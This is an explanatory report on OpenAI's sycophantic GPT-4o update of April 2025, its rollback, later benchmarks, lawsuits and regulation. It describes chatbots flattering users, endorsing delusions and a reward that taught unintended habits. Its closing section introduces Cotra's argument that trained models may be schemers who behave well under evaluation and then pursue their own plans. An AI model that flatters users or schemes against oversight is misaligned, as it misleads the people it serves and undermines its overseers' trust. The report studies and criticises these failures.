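A newer method might detect sycophancy better than fixed questions do. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content, using a sample that resembled real user traffic with identifying details removed. In the system card for the earlier GPT-5.4, OpenAI acknowledged that such estimates are imperfect, because usage changes over time and the full context of a conversation is hard to rebuild. But it said that in past research the method could predict whether a model would bring very large increases in bad behaviour. HH seems to have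 been such a case, since the whole model shifted and users noticed within days. However, the GPT-5.5 estimates concern content that breaks OpenAI's rules, and praising a bad business plan does not break them.

It is less clear whether OpenAI still checks for sycophancy separately in its review. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for mental health, hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users, but none for sycophancy in the sections on health and alignment. OpenAI may report the result under another heading or run the test without publishing it.

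### How a habit of mentioning goblins got through

OpenAI also promised to give more weight to spot checks by staff. A later case tested both that promise and the company's ability to find out what a reward is teaching. Beginning with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that people noticed the habit, which had not shown up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training measure. After GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to count them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, increases the company did not find especially alarming.

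The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was happening. Users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared pairs of training outputs that answered the same task, where only one output contained "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the output with the creature word higher. OpenAI had applied that reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. The company attributes this spread to a loop in which some of the model's rewarded outputs became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even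 more likely to use the words.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Employees testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins, and the company added an instruction telling it to avoid them. OpenAI had applied the same kind of patch to the April update on the first Sunday night.

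Goblins are harmless, so releasing a model that often mentions them is a very different decision from releasing HH. Still, staff and users again noticed the problem before the automated evaluations detected it, and a reward had again favoured something nobody intended. The diagnosis had improved, however. OpenAI identified the reward responsible and published figures to support its account, which it did not do for the April update.

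The paired comparison could also work as a check before training. Engineers could write a candid and a flattering answer to each of a few thousand questions and see which kind a proposed thumbs signal scores higher. Flattery is harder to identify than a word, so people would have to judge whether the answers in each pair differed in candour and nothing else that users care about.

### Promises three and four: alpha tests and fuller release notes

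OpenAI planned to introduce an alpha phase "in some cases", in which volunteers would try a model before launch. This promise was more cautious than its others, and there is little public evidence that OpenAI kept it. Rai and Digital Trends both credit internal testing with finding the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and neither mentions volunteers.

An alpha phase would let volunteers explain what bothers them about a model, which an A/B test does not. But the volunteers would probably resemble the vocal users who objected to HH within a day more than the people most at risk from flattery, such as someone in the middle of a delusion who finds the model's agreement reasonable.

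The record on disclosure is better. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. On 3 October 2025 it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the work. More than 170 mental health experts had helped, and the company said responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. But the addendum is dated 27 October, more than three weeks after people began using the new version.

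By May 2026, an update to the default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had its own system card. In it, OpenAI explained that it had built its benchmark for disallowed content around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates did not represent average use. The short release note for HH gave no test results or limitations.

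## Did going back to the earlier version end the flattery?

The rollback removed the most blatant flattery but left a milder form. OpenAI almost certainly restored the March version, one of the two updates that Altman had just called "too sycophant-y and annoying". That version remained ChatGPT's default for more than three months, compared with less than a week for the April update.

### Which version came back

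Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to its late March release, which staff called GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead identifies the restored version as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from November 2024. Going back that far would have undone the January and March updates as well as the April one.

OpenAI's statements suggest that it went back to the March version. On 29 April it wrote in its release notes that it had "reverted the most recent update", and on 2 May it described a full rollback to "the previous GPT‑4o version". The release notes list 27 March as the date of the last GPT-4o update before April's. According to the Times, OpenAI also had a motive to return to that version, because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

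The November date may come from how OpenAI names models in its API, which lets developers' software send requests to a model. Some API names include a date and always refer to the same model. The name chatgpt-4o-latest refers to whichever version ChatGPT is using, according to The Decoder. OpenAI gave developers the March version under that undated name and said a dated one would follow in the coming weeks. Someone looking for the last dated GPT-4o before April could easily have picked November's.

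Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes a 27 April post in which Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", those of 27 March and 25 April. OpenAI's March release note doesn't mention a problem. It describes a more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative" model that used fewer emojis and seemed to early testers to understand what they meant.

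The problem may be older than the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that in March Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Unless all the emails arrived in the last five days of the month, when the March version was available, some of the senders had been using the January version.

### Outside tests of GPT-4o

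Putting the same questions to the January, March and April versions would be the cleanest way to measure the rollback's effect. But outside researchers mostly tested GPT-4o before the April update or months after it, and used different definitions of sycophancy.

*SycEval*, the earliest of these studies, appeared in February 2025, before both of the updates that Altman complained about. The researchers, who included Koyejo of Stanford, asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine and disputed their answers, but did not measure praise. ChatGPT-4o gave way in 56.7% of cases and Gemini in 62.5%. Across the three models, giving way led to a correct answer in 43.5% of cases and to an incorrect one in 14.7%, so about three-quarters of what the study counted as sycophancy improved the answer. The remaining quarter is closer to what would hurt the café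 owner, who might insist on her $8,000 until the model agreed.

In *ELEPHANT*, a May 2025 study of personal advice, eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases on average, far more often than people did. EMARKETER reports that GPT-4o was the most sycophantic model and Gemini 1.5 Flash the least. The ranking can't show whether the rollback worked, because it compares GPT-4o with other companies' models and not with earlier versions of GPT-4o.

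Gemini came out worst in *SycEval* and best in *ELEPHANT*. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite this reversal as a sign that the two benchmarks measure different behaviour. The studies used different Gemini models, which may explain some of it. But *Syco-bench* points the same way. Its four tests measure whether a model:

- sides with the user over a friend in an argument
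- shifts its position to match the user's
- prefers an idea because the user thought of it
- plays along with delusional statements

Models that did badly on one test did not reliably do badly on the others. A rollback could therefore fix one of these behaviors and leave another unchanged.

Just after the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. ChatGPT said she might be one in a metaphorical sense, but that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, began its reply to the same question with "Nah". ChatGPT's answer doesn't show how it would behave in a longer conversation. The user whom it had reportedly called a divine messenger said this happened after an hour of conversation, which a single question wouldn't reproduce.

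Longer tests came that summer. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a benchmark by the AI researcher Sam Paech. A model called Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced person in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, and another model grades the tested model's replies. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model and GPT-5, its newest model at the time, both scored over 86 for safety, compared with 22.4 for one version of DeepSeek-R1.

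### GPT-5 compared with the restored model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users. The GPT-5 system card includes a sycophancy test on a fixed set of messages, where a lower score is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

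The GPT-4o in that comparison was presumably the March version, because OpenAI's release notes list no new GPT-4o model after the rollback, only a May change to its system prompt. OpenAI said that month that the restored model gave "more balanced responses". That was probably true compared with the April update, but the restored model was nearly three times as sycophantic as its successor on OpenAI's own test.

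Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) made an independent comparison in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They adapted 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages, including one from a person who had slept two hours and believed that the lifts were stopping on the floors they thought of. Kimi K2 again played the user. For half of the 56 conversations, research assistants pasted the messages by hand into ChatGPT, the interface ordinary people use, and the other half went through the API. Two research assistants graded every reply, marking each instance of praise or sycophancy from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The score is the average total per reply.

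| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed messages | 0.145 | 0.052 | 64% |
| OpenAI, live traffic, free users | not published | not published | 69% |
| OpenAI, live traffic, paying users | not published | not published | 75% |
| Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT | 1.66 | 0.78 | 53% |
| Kirgis and colleagues, API | 1.98 | 0.77 | 61% |

Both sets of tests show a large improvement, though it was smaller in the independent tests. A good deal of praise remained. Even if every instance was mild, a score of 0.78 means almost eight instances in every ten replies.

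In ChatGPT, GPT-5 also scored much lower than GPT-4o for reinforcing delusions (1.06 against 3.57). But the score for pushing back on something wrong or problematic rose only from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.44 for GPT-5. So a model that no longer calls the café owner's plan brilliant may still not tell her that her sum is wrong.

Each figure in the audit comes from only 14 conversations with a simulated user, and the two human graders agreed on sycophancy only slightly more often than chance. Their average scores could still be sound, and the overall order of the models stayed the same when GPT-5 did the grading. Kirgis and colleagues also used temporary chats, so they could not test the effect of memory, which OpenAI had said could make sycophancy worse.

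GPT-4o's score in ChatGPT may also make the model look better than it was. By the time of the audit, OpenAI had said it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that this happened through the API. Such rerouting could help explain why "GPT-4o" referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. One assistant noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT calmed the user and recommended professional help for about five turns, then began escalating rapidly around the seventh.

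In mid-August, the API version of GPT-5's chat model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on those 14 openings. In early October, the same test gave the reverse ratio. OpenAI's 3 October update for people in distress may explain some of the change. The August result also suggests that Spiral-Bench's score of over 86 was for a different version of GPT-5, perhaps one that reasons before answering.

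Psychiatrists' findings were also mixed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 a team from Stanford and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

### The protests, GPT-4o's return and its retirement

Many users did not want the improvement and complained that GPT-5 was cold, had forgotten their rapport, and could not follow the private language they had built up with GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues report that Altman announced almost at once that GPT-4o would come back for paying customers. Within days of replacing GPT-4o, OpenAI was again selling a model it knew to be more sycophantic, this time at users' request.

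On 14 October 2025 Altman promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality "more like what people liked about 4o". He said ChatGPT should act like a friend only if the user wanted that, and that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". By late November customers could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

A model can be warm without being sycophantic. The approved sample reply to the McRib haiku in the Model Spec was warm and still mentioned the syllable count. But Klem and Peters cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. GPT-5.1 Instant, released a month after Altman's promise, scored slightly worse on OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and mental health, though OpenAI did not attribute this to the model's manner.

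OpenAI's release notes for the following months show it adjusting the tone repeatedly, and not always in the same direction:

- On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational.
- On 10 February it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone".
- On 3 March it released an update to GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer caveats, which can interrupt a conversation.
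- On 16 March it cut "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" from the same model.

The teasers are the most interesting of these because they invite another message. The Model Behavior team had objected to the April update partly because its replies pushed too hard to keep the conversation going. OpenAI has not explained how GPT-5.3 Instant came to write teasers.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, together with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, where OpenAI made no changes at that time. The retirement, rather than the rollback, finally removed the March version from ChatGPT, about ten months after its release.

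### Sycophancy in 2026

In the broadest recent comparison of rival chatbots, Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They took their questions from *ELEPHANT*, which uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The first set contained 1,000 posts by people the forum had blamed. A grader checked whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's account of the situation.

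For the second set, Klem and Peters gave each model both sides of 1,000 quarrels and asked for a one-word verdict. In one quarrel, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and a second version tells the story from the mother's side. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong counts as morally sycophantic.

This table combines the four measures. Klem and Peters ran each test both in the companies' consumer chatbots and through their APIs.

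| Model | Consumer chatbot | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

ChatGPT had the highest sycophancy rate among the consumer chatbots, at about four in five replies. Some of those replies may have been harmless, because the test counts gently worded criticism as sycophantic, and Klem and Peters accept that some of the behaviour could be ordinary politeness or empathy. Clearing both sides of a quarrel is harder to excuse, because the forum had found one of them at fault. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the consumer chatbot than through the API, while DeepSeek did it less often in its chatbot (43.0%) than through the API (82.3%).

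The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* had named as the restored model, graded the first set. Two people also graded a sample of the replies as a check. A model from a family known for flattery may be biased about what counts as excessive, although any such bias would apply to all four chatbots.

The gap between chatbot and API matters for judging companies' own results. Most researchers test models through the API, and OpenAI says the results in its system cards come from offline tests unless noted otherwise. If the pattern for ChatGPT-5.3 is typical, such tests could make a model look less sycophantic than it is for the public. But the audit by Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o worse through the API, so no fixed adjustment can correct for the gap. Klem and Peters could not tell what caused the gap, though the consumer chatbots may have extra instructions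 to be warm and supportive.

The makers of all four models have since released newer ones, and there is evidence of progress in more serious conversations. *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends article drawing on an October 2026 report in The Wall Street Journal, cites two outside studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings are compatible with a high rate of sycophancy about everyday quarrels, because a developer can teach a model to be careful with signs of psychosis without changing how it treats someone who has been unkind to a friend.

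Rivals have uneven records too. In the Anthropic figures that Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality, about four times its rate for personal guidance as a whole. People often bring untestable beliefs to such conversations, which may make it easier to agree with them. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table, since Anthropic sampled real conversations and used its own classifier.

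Sycophancy may be getting worse across the industry. Губайловский (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Almost half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three weaknesses grew, including sycophancy. False references are easy to check and nobody wants them, whereas many people like being agreed with.

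ChatGPT's users disagree about whether it still flatters them. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, reports that some found it as bad as ever, though the writer's own five informal tests suggested otherwise. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter answers and cut excessively flattering language, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* (2026). The update applied to Free and Go users and people who were not logged in, but did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

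Earlier that month OpenAI had also rewritten the Model Spec. Tom's Guide reports that the new edition keeps honesty as one of five core values but drops most of the detailed rules on style, so that the tone adapts to each person's preferences. The system prompt at the April 2025 launch was also meant to adapt the model to users' preferences, and told it to match the user's "vibe". Much will depend on whether training keeps tone separate from substance. If the café owner prefers a cheerful answer, she can have one that still gives the correct total.

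### Does OpenAI still train on what users like?

OpenAI never promised to stop training on user preferences. In its first post on the rollback, it promised only to give long-term satisfaction more weight. By the time it launched GPT-5, it was already training on user preferences again, in a different way. GPT-5 includes a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers each message. According to the system card, OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as how often users prefer the responses, when they switch models and whether the answers are correct.

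The router only chooses which model answers, so it can't learn to write flattery as GPT-4o did, but it can learn which model people prefer for each kind of message. If people preferred the quicker, more agreeable model when they asked about their own plans, training on preference rates would make the router choose that model more often for those questions, unless the measure of correctness offset the effect.

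In December 2025, two months after Turley's "Code Orange", Altman sent staff a "code red" memo about improving ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that he asked for "better use of user signals". The phrase could cover thumbs clicks, choices between two answers and return visits, with no indication of how much weight each should get. But the Journal also reported on LUPO, the training on choices between two answers that had helped to make GPT-4o popular. In that context, Altman seems more likely to have been asking for greater use of such data than warning about it.

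OpenAI's later statements are consistent with that reading, though none mentions thumbs ratings. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at its standard and light settings, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. This changed a product setting and not a training reward, but OpenAI based the change on what users like, and it left the model less time to check an answer. In March the company wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, which could mean that OpenAI had acted on complaints or had trained the model on ratings. The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 lists information from users among the training data but does not specify whether that includes their clicks.

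OpenAI probably still trains on user approval in some form. Since April 2025, it has also started measuring sycophancy, and it used a sycophancy score as a separate reward in training GPT-5. How well this works depends on the relative weight of user approval and the sycophancy score, and OpenAI has published neither weight.

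## What harm was done, and how much of it belongs to this update?

Accounts of the harm often mix the April update, which was live for less than a week, with GPT-4o's sycophancy in the months around it and with chatbot failures that have little to do with flattery. Most of the serious harm that families and reporters attribute to ChatGPT probably did not come from the update. In four court cases with firm dates, people died either before the update or months after OpenAI withdrew it.

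### The New York Times count

In November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that The New York Times had uncovered nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The article does not explain how the reporters found the cases or what they counted as a crisis, and it does not attribute any of the cases to the April update. It describes ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer, and for most of that time the default was the March version.

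Some of the cases resemble the replies that people posted online in April. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a young mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension.

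The count is a poor measure of how common such crises were. It is probably too low, because reporters can find only people who come forward or whose relatives do. OpenAI's investigators were also not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, though they did search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. But ChatGPT did not necessarily cause every crisis that happened during a conversation with it. It has hundreds of millions of users, and some will become ill while using it whatever it writes.

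After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures describe users of a later, less sycophantic model, and don't show how many people any version had harmed. Altman concluded that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

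### When the best-known cases happened

The dates of four cases that led to lawsuits can be compared with those of the update, which began reaching users on 24 April 2025 and was gone by late on 29 April.

| Case | Dates | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16, California | Began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025; died on 11 April | 13 days before the rollout |
| Florida State University shooting | 17 April 2025 | A week before the rollout |
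| Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, Connecticut | Died in August 2025 | More than three months after the rollback |
| Mathias Habib, 15, Lebanon | Died on 22 April 2026 | Almost a year after the rollback |

The April update cannot have contributed to Raine's death. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That is a different fault from a reward that favours flattery, although a tendency to go along with the user could make it worse.

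The Soelberg case fits the definition of sycophancy more closely. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. The family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The complaint describes conversations in the weeks before the deaths, long after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. If the family is right, a version that OpenAI kept or introduced after the rollback could still endorse a dangerous delusion.

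The other two cases have less to do with flattery. The widow of a man killed in the Florida shooting says that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in its conversations with the accused gunman (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). Mathias Habib's parents allege that ChatGPT introduced bleak philosophical ideas he had not asked about, and that it neither alerted anyone nor ended the conversation when he mentioned suicide. His conversations took this turn in January 2026, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so he cannot have been using that model in ChatGPT during his last two months.

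The July 2025 brief by Georgetown Law discusses the April update alongside several cases of delusion. In one, a man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia formed a romantic attachment to ChatGPT and later died in a confrontation with police. The brief gives no dates for these cases, so a reader could easily assume that the April update caused them.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the Times count could belong to the update. Between 27 March 2025 and the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August, the March version was ChatGPT's default for about 128 days and the April update for about four. If the nearly 50 crises had been spread evenly over that period, one or two would have fallen within those four days. Even if the April update had been ten times as likely per day to cause a crisis, its share would be about 24%, or 12 cases:

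$$\frac{4 \times 10}{4 \times 10 + 128} \approx 0.24$$

The tenfold figure is invented, and crises can't be cleanly assigned to one version of the model by date. The Times reported that the effects lasted weeks or months for some people. Someone whose delusion began in March could have talked to the April update for a few days, become more convinced, and then returned to a version that still agreed with them. To measure the update's part in such a case, an investigator would need the conversations and a record of which version wrote each reply.

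Less dramatic harm is even harder to count. If the café owner resigned on 26 April because ChatGPT praised her plan, she would not appear in a count of mental health crises, and she might never connect her losses with that conversation.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

Researchers can measure the smaller kind of harm by giving people a sycophantic chatbot and a more candid one and comparing the results. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) did this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to repair each of two faulty programs that trained predictive models. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students used the sycophantic chatbot for one program and the candid one for the other, in varying order.

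Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this to whichever chatbot was answering. The only difference was that the researchers instructed one chatbot to be sycophantic. When a student's question contained a mistaken belief, that chatbot usually endorsed it, while the other tended to correct it.

The researchers scored each repaired model by its F1-score, which combines how many of the model's positive predictions are right with how many of the true positives it finds. They then expressed the student's gain as a share of the largest gain available:

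$$\text{improvement} = \frac{F1_{\text{student}} - F1_{\text{faulty}}}{F1_{\text{fully repaired}} - F1_{\text{faulty}}}$$

Students achieved 49.3% of the available improvement with the candid chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably better than zero. If the faulty model had scored 0.50 and a full repair 0.80, the average student would have reached about 0.65 with the candid chatbot and 0.51 with the sycophantic one. Results varied widely among students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant (*p* = .003).

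Students using the sycophantic chatbot relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions, compared with 3% for students using the other chatbot. Their confidence was also misplaced. Before and after each task, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). After the researchers adjusted for earlier ratings and other differences, the sycophantic chatbot's users scored about 22 points lower on a measure that rises with confidence in correct beliefs and falls with confidence in wrong ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many statements they judged correctly.

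The students rated the sycophantic chatbot and the other chatbot equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71% noticed no difference between them. Thumbs-down ratings can warn of a problem only if users notice it, and most of these students did not.

The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The candid chatbot was given a diagnosis of each student's mistakes, which a real assistant would have to work out. The researchers also had students write down their theories before they started, because in earlier trials the two chatbots had behaved similarly when people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code. The café owner might therefore do better to ask ChatGPT to estimate her daily takings than to ask whether it agrees with her estimate.

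The sycophantic chatbot in Bo and colleagues' experiment agreed with mistaken beliefs but was designed not to lavish praise on the students. The April update did both, and the praise made its sycophancy obvious. Agreement without praise is closer to what could have gone unnoticed in the March version. The experiment does not show how flattery affects someone in a quarrel or a delusion.

Some evidence on dependence predates the update. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. They wanted to know whether a more humanlike voice would affect emotional wellbeing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the voice made no difference, and the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them worse, or people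 who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, the finding casts doubt on OpenAI's use of return visits as a sign of success.

### The lawsuits

Raine's parents filed the first of the California cases in August 2025, and seven more followed on 6 November. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and the other three concern psychological injury. Lawyers for the November plaintiffs petitioned for a single court to handle all eight, saying that every case involves GPT-4o and harm that arose "in or after April 2025". That period includes the weeks before the update, and Raine died during them, on 11 April.

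The petition lists ChatGPT's "heightened sycophancy" among several features that it says fostered dependence, along with a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, pressure to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that such a motion is a partisan document. The petition also treats GPT-4o as a single version, although OpenAI updated it several times. This is reasonable in an argument for joint hearings, but a claim about the April update would need to separate the versions. The plaintiffs have not based their case on the update. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), one of the November complaints blames the upgrade to GPT-4o as a whole. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing plaintiffs, describes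 the litigation in its *Case Update* as a claim that GPT-4o is a defective product.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 of the cases (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order re*, 2026). He left out a 13th, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton, because the court had not received proof of proper notice. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). It now includes the Habib case, so it extends well beyond GPT-4o.

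OpenAI denies responsibility, and in the Raine case it argued that any cause lay wholly or partly in the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Whether OpenAI could foresee such use will probably be an important dispute. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at the company, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she tested how an earlier OpenAI model answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found some of its replies disturbing.

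OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If a court agrees, the families could lose their strict liability claims, which can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but they would still have claims such as negligence. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a Florida federal court against three lawsuits over the university shooting, and adds that it is not liable for criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

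Courts have not settled the question. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that a court in a case against Character.AI, which makes chatbot characters, treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. That reasoning may help plaintiffs who describe sycophancy as a design choice. The article also lists as unresolved whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's answers, and whether Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, applies to them.

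The rulings so far have been procedural. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the suit brought for Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had argued that it duplicated the state case over his mother's death. Seeborg found the cases different enough to continue side by side, because a chatbot might contribute to a suicide without being responsible for a killing, or the reverse. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

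For cases that arose after the rollback, the April update may matter more as evidence of what OpenAI knew than as a cause of harm. By 2 May 2025 the company had said publicly that sycophancy could raise mental health concerns, and it had restored a version that Altman had called too sycophantic. A plaintiff harmed that summer can argue that OpenAI had been warned. Raine's parents cannot use the May statement this way, because their son died before it appeared.

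### What regulators have done with the episode

Four former senior technology officials from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department soon used the April update as a case study in the Georgetown brief. They suggested that enforcers ask what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before 25 April, who approved the release, what score would have stopped it, how the company had checked that its fixes worked, and whether it had told users that they might have received replies that encouraged anger or impulsive acts. Such a notice would have mattered most to people who had acted on the advice, because the rollback changed only future answers.

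The brief also connects the release to cuts in OpenAI's safety work. It notes that the company disbanded a safety team in 2024 and, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report, substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The timing is suggestive, but the brief does not show that the cuts affected the April update.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence. Many of their claims resemble those that states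 made against Meta over social media, which Meta settled in August.

The states coordinated their eight October lawsuits, hired the same counsel and filed complaints with long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent findings. Return visits played a role in OpenAI's choice of the April update, which gives some support to the states' argument about engagement. The states will need more evidence, such as internal records from the weeks before 24 April, to show that OpenAI meant to make users dependent.

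## Does the episode show that training on human approval instils human values, or a stand-in for them?

The lawsuits depend largely on what OpenAI knew and intended. Researchers who worry about advanced AI ask what the training method does even when the developer means well. A model trained on human judgements may come to pursue what people value, or only the closest substitute the developer can measure. In April 2025, OpenAI's measurements included users' thumbs-up ratings.

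### The older argument

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra compares an AI developer to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no CVs or references and can judge applicants only by how they behave in a trial. Some applicants are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy now, or Schemers, who behave well until they have the job and then follow plans of their own. All three types can pass the trial, so the child can't tell which one they have hired.

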